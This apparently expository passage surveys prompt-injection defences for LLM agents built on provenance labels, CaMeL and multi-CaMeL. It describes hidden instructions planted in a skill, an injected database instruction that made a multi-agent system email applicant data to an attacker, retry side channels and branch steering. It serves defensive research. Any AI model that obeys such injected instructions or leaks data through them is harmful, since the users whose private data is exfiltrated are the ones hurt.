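Separation can fail when provenance labels are wrong. In one published attack, a researcher took a skill from a collection curated by OpenAI and added instructions in invisible characters. Claude followed them when a user ran the skill. Chang and colleagues classify the skill as a trusted source because the user had accepted it as part of the agent, so an information-flow policy would have let it influence the agent's actions. A detector that examined the raw characters could easily have caught the hidden instructions.

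Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one could search a database of job applicants, and one could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to someone else.

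CaMeL worked correctly in the first two agents, whose planners never saw the injected instruction. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added an email to the plan. The data went to the attacker even though each agent had followed its own rules.

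Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this problem can arise in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that an agent can pass the result of one tool to another, which most useful agents can. The problem was rare on *MultiAgentDojo*, their adaptation of *AgentDojo* for groups of agents. With 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL separately. All the remaining successes came from labels lost between agents.

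### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through something other than the data a program openly sends, such as whether the program finishes. CaMeL's original software tries again when a program fails. If a policy check that depends on private data causes the failure, an observer who can see the retries learns something about that data.

Each such yes-or-no observation reveals at most one bit, but an attacker can combine several. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3, so 14 observations could be enough to identify it. The attacker would still need a way to make the program test the right conditions, which makes the attack much harder than the small number of observations implies.

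Untrusted data can also determine which of the planner's prewritten steps run. A program might send another agent one request if a document lists an order as arrived and a different request if it lists the order as late, so whoever controls the document decides which request goes out. Researchers call this branch steering. CaMeL permits it because it adds no steps to the plan, but the stricter noninterference property that Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda would rule it out.

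Detectors are of little use against these leaks because the program's behaviour, rather than any text, reveals the information. At most, a detector might recognise the injected text that an attacker uses to set up a leak.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem of lost labels with a system called multi-CaMeL. When one agent delegates work to another, it sends an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a separate set of values, which the second agent's planner cannot read. The values keep their provenance labels. In the applicant example, the messaging agent's planner would read only an instruction to send the enclosed summary to Julie.

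None of the 4,745 attacks in *MultiAgentDojo* succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but these were standard attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all the ones it was tested on even without a defence. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was on average 3.2 points lower than that of agents that used CaMeL separately, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. The current software, like CaMeL, also does not track some conditions, so it may occasionally give a value the wrong label.

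The smaller losses for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 support the argument that separation will cause smaller losses as models improve, because better models write programs that allow for more possibilities. The trend has exceptions, and better planning cannot help when the necessary step depends on something unpredictable. But a developer who tried CaMeL with a weak model in 2025 may have seen a much larger loss than the same design would cause today.

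Developers can also build narrower agents. An agent with a few familiar tools needs fewer policies, and its developer can describe every output format. Chang and colleagues note that a program that summarises one document at a time faces very different attacks from an email assistant with a long memory. But narrow agents are not always easy to protect. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the marketplace agent only resolved disputes, using eight tools, yet CaMeL completed fewer tasks in that environment than in either of the other two.

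Better default policies would spare developers from writing their own from scratch. The company that makes a payment tool could specify which kinds of source may set an amount or a recipient, and every agent that used the tool would inherit those rules. Progent's results suggest that policy quality matters a great deal. Progent completed 88.4% of marketplace tasks and 89.7% of tasks in the code project, about twice its rate in the office software. Defaults strict enough to stop the inflated refund would still have to allow for companies with different rules about who sets the price.

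Labels could also record which decisions a source may settle. Zhang and colleagues propose that software accept each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. An existing system, AuthGraph, tries to do this by deriving a map of authorised sources from the user's request. Zhang and colleagues did not test AuthGraph, and they point out that it depends on that map being right.

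They did try a simpler version, telling the model in its prompt which sources to believe in each environment. Attack success fell from 17.0% to 8.9%, and the agents completed 99.3% of tasks when there was no attack. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, only 2.8% of attacks succeeded. The prompt stated the same principles the team had used to design the cases, so it would probably work less well elsewhere, and it still relies on separation inside the model. Like AuthGraph, it works best when one source clearly overrides the others. In the camera dispute, the user wanted the agent to weigh the evidence. The agent could learn from a list of trusted sources which rules to apply, but not whose measurements were honest.
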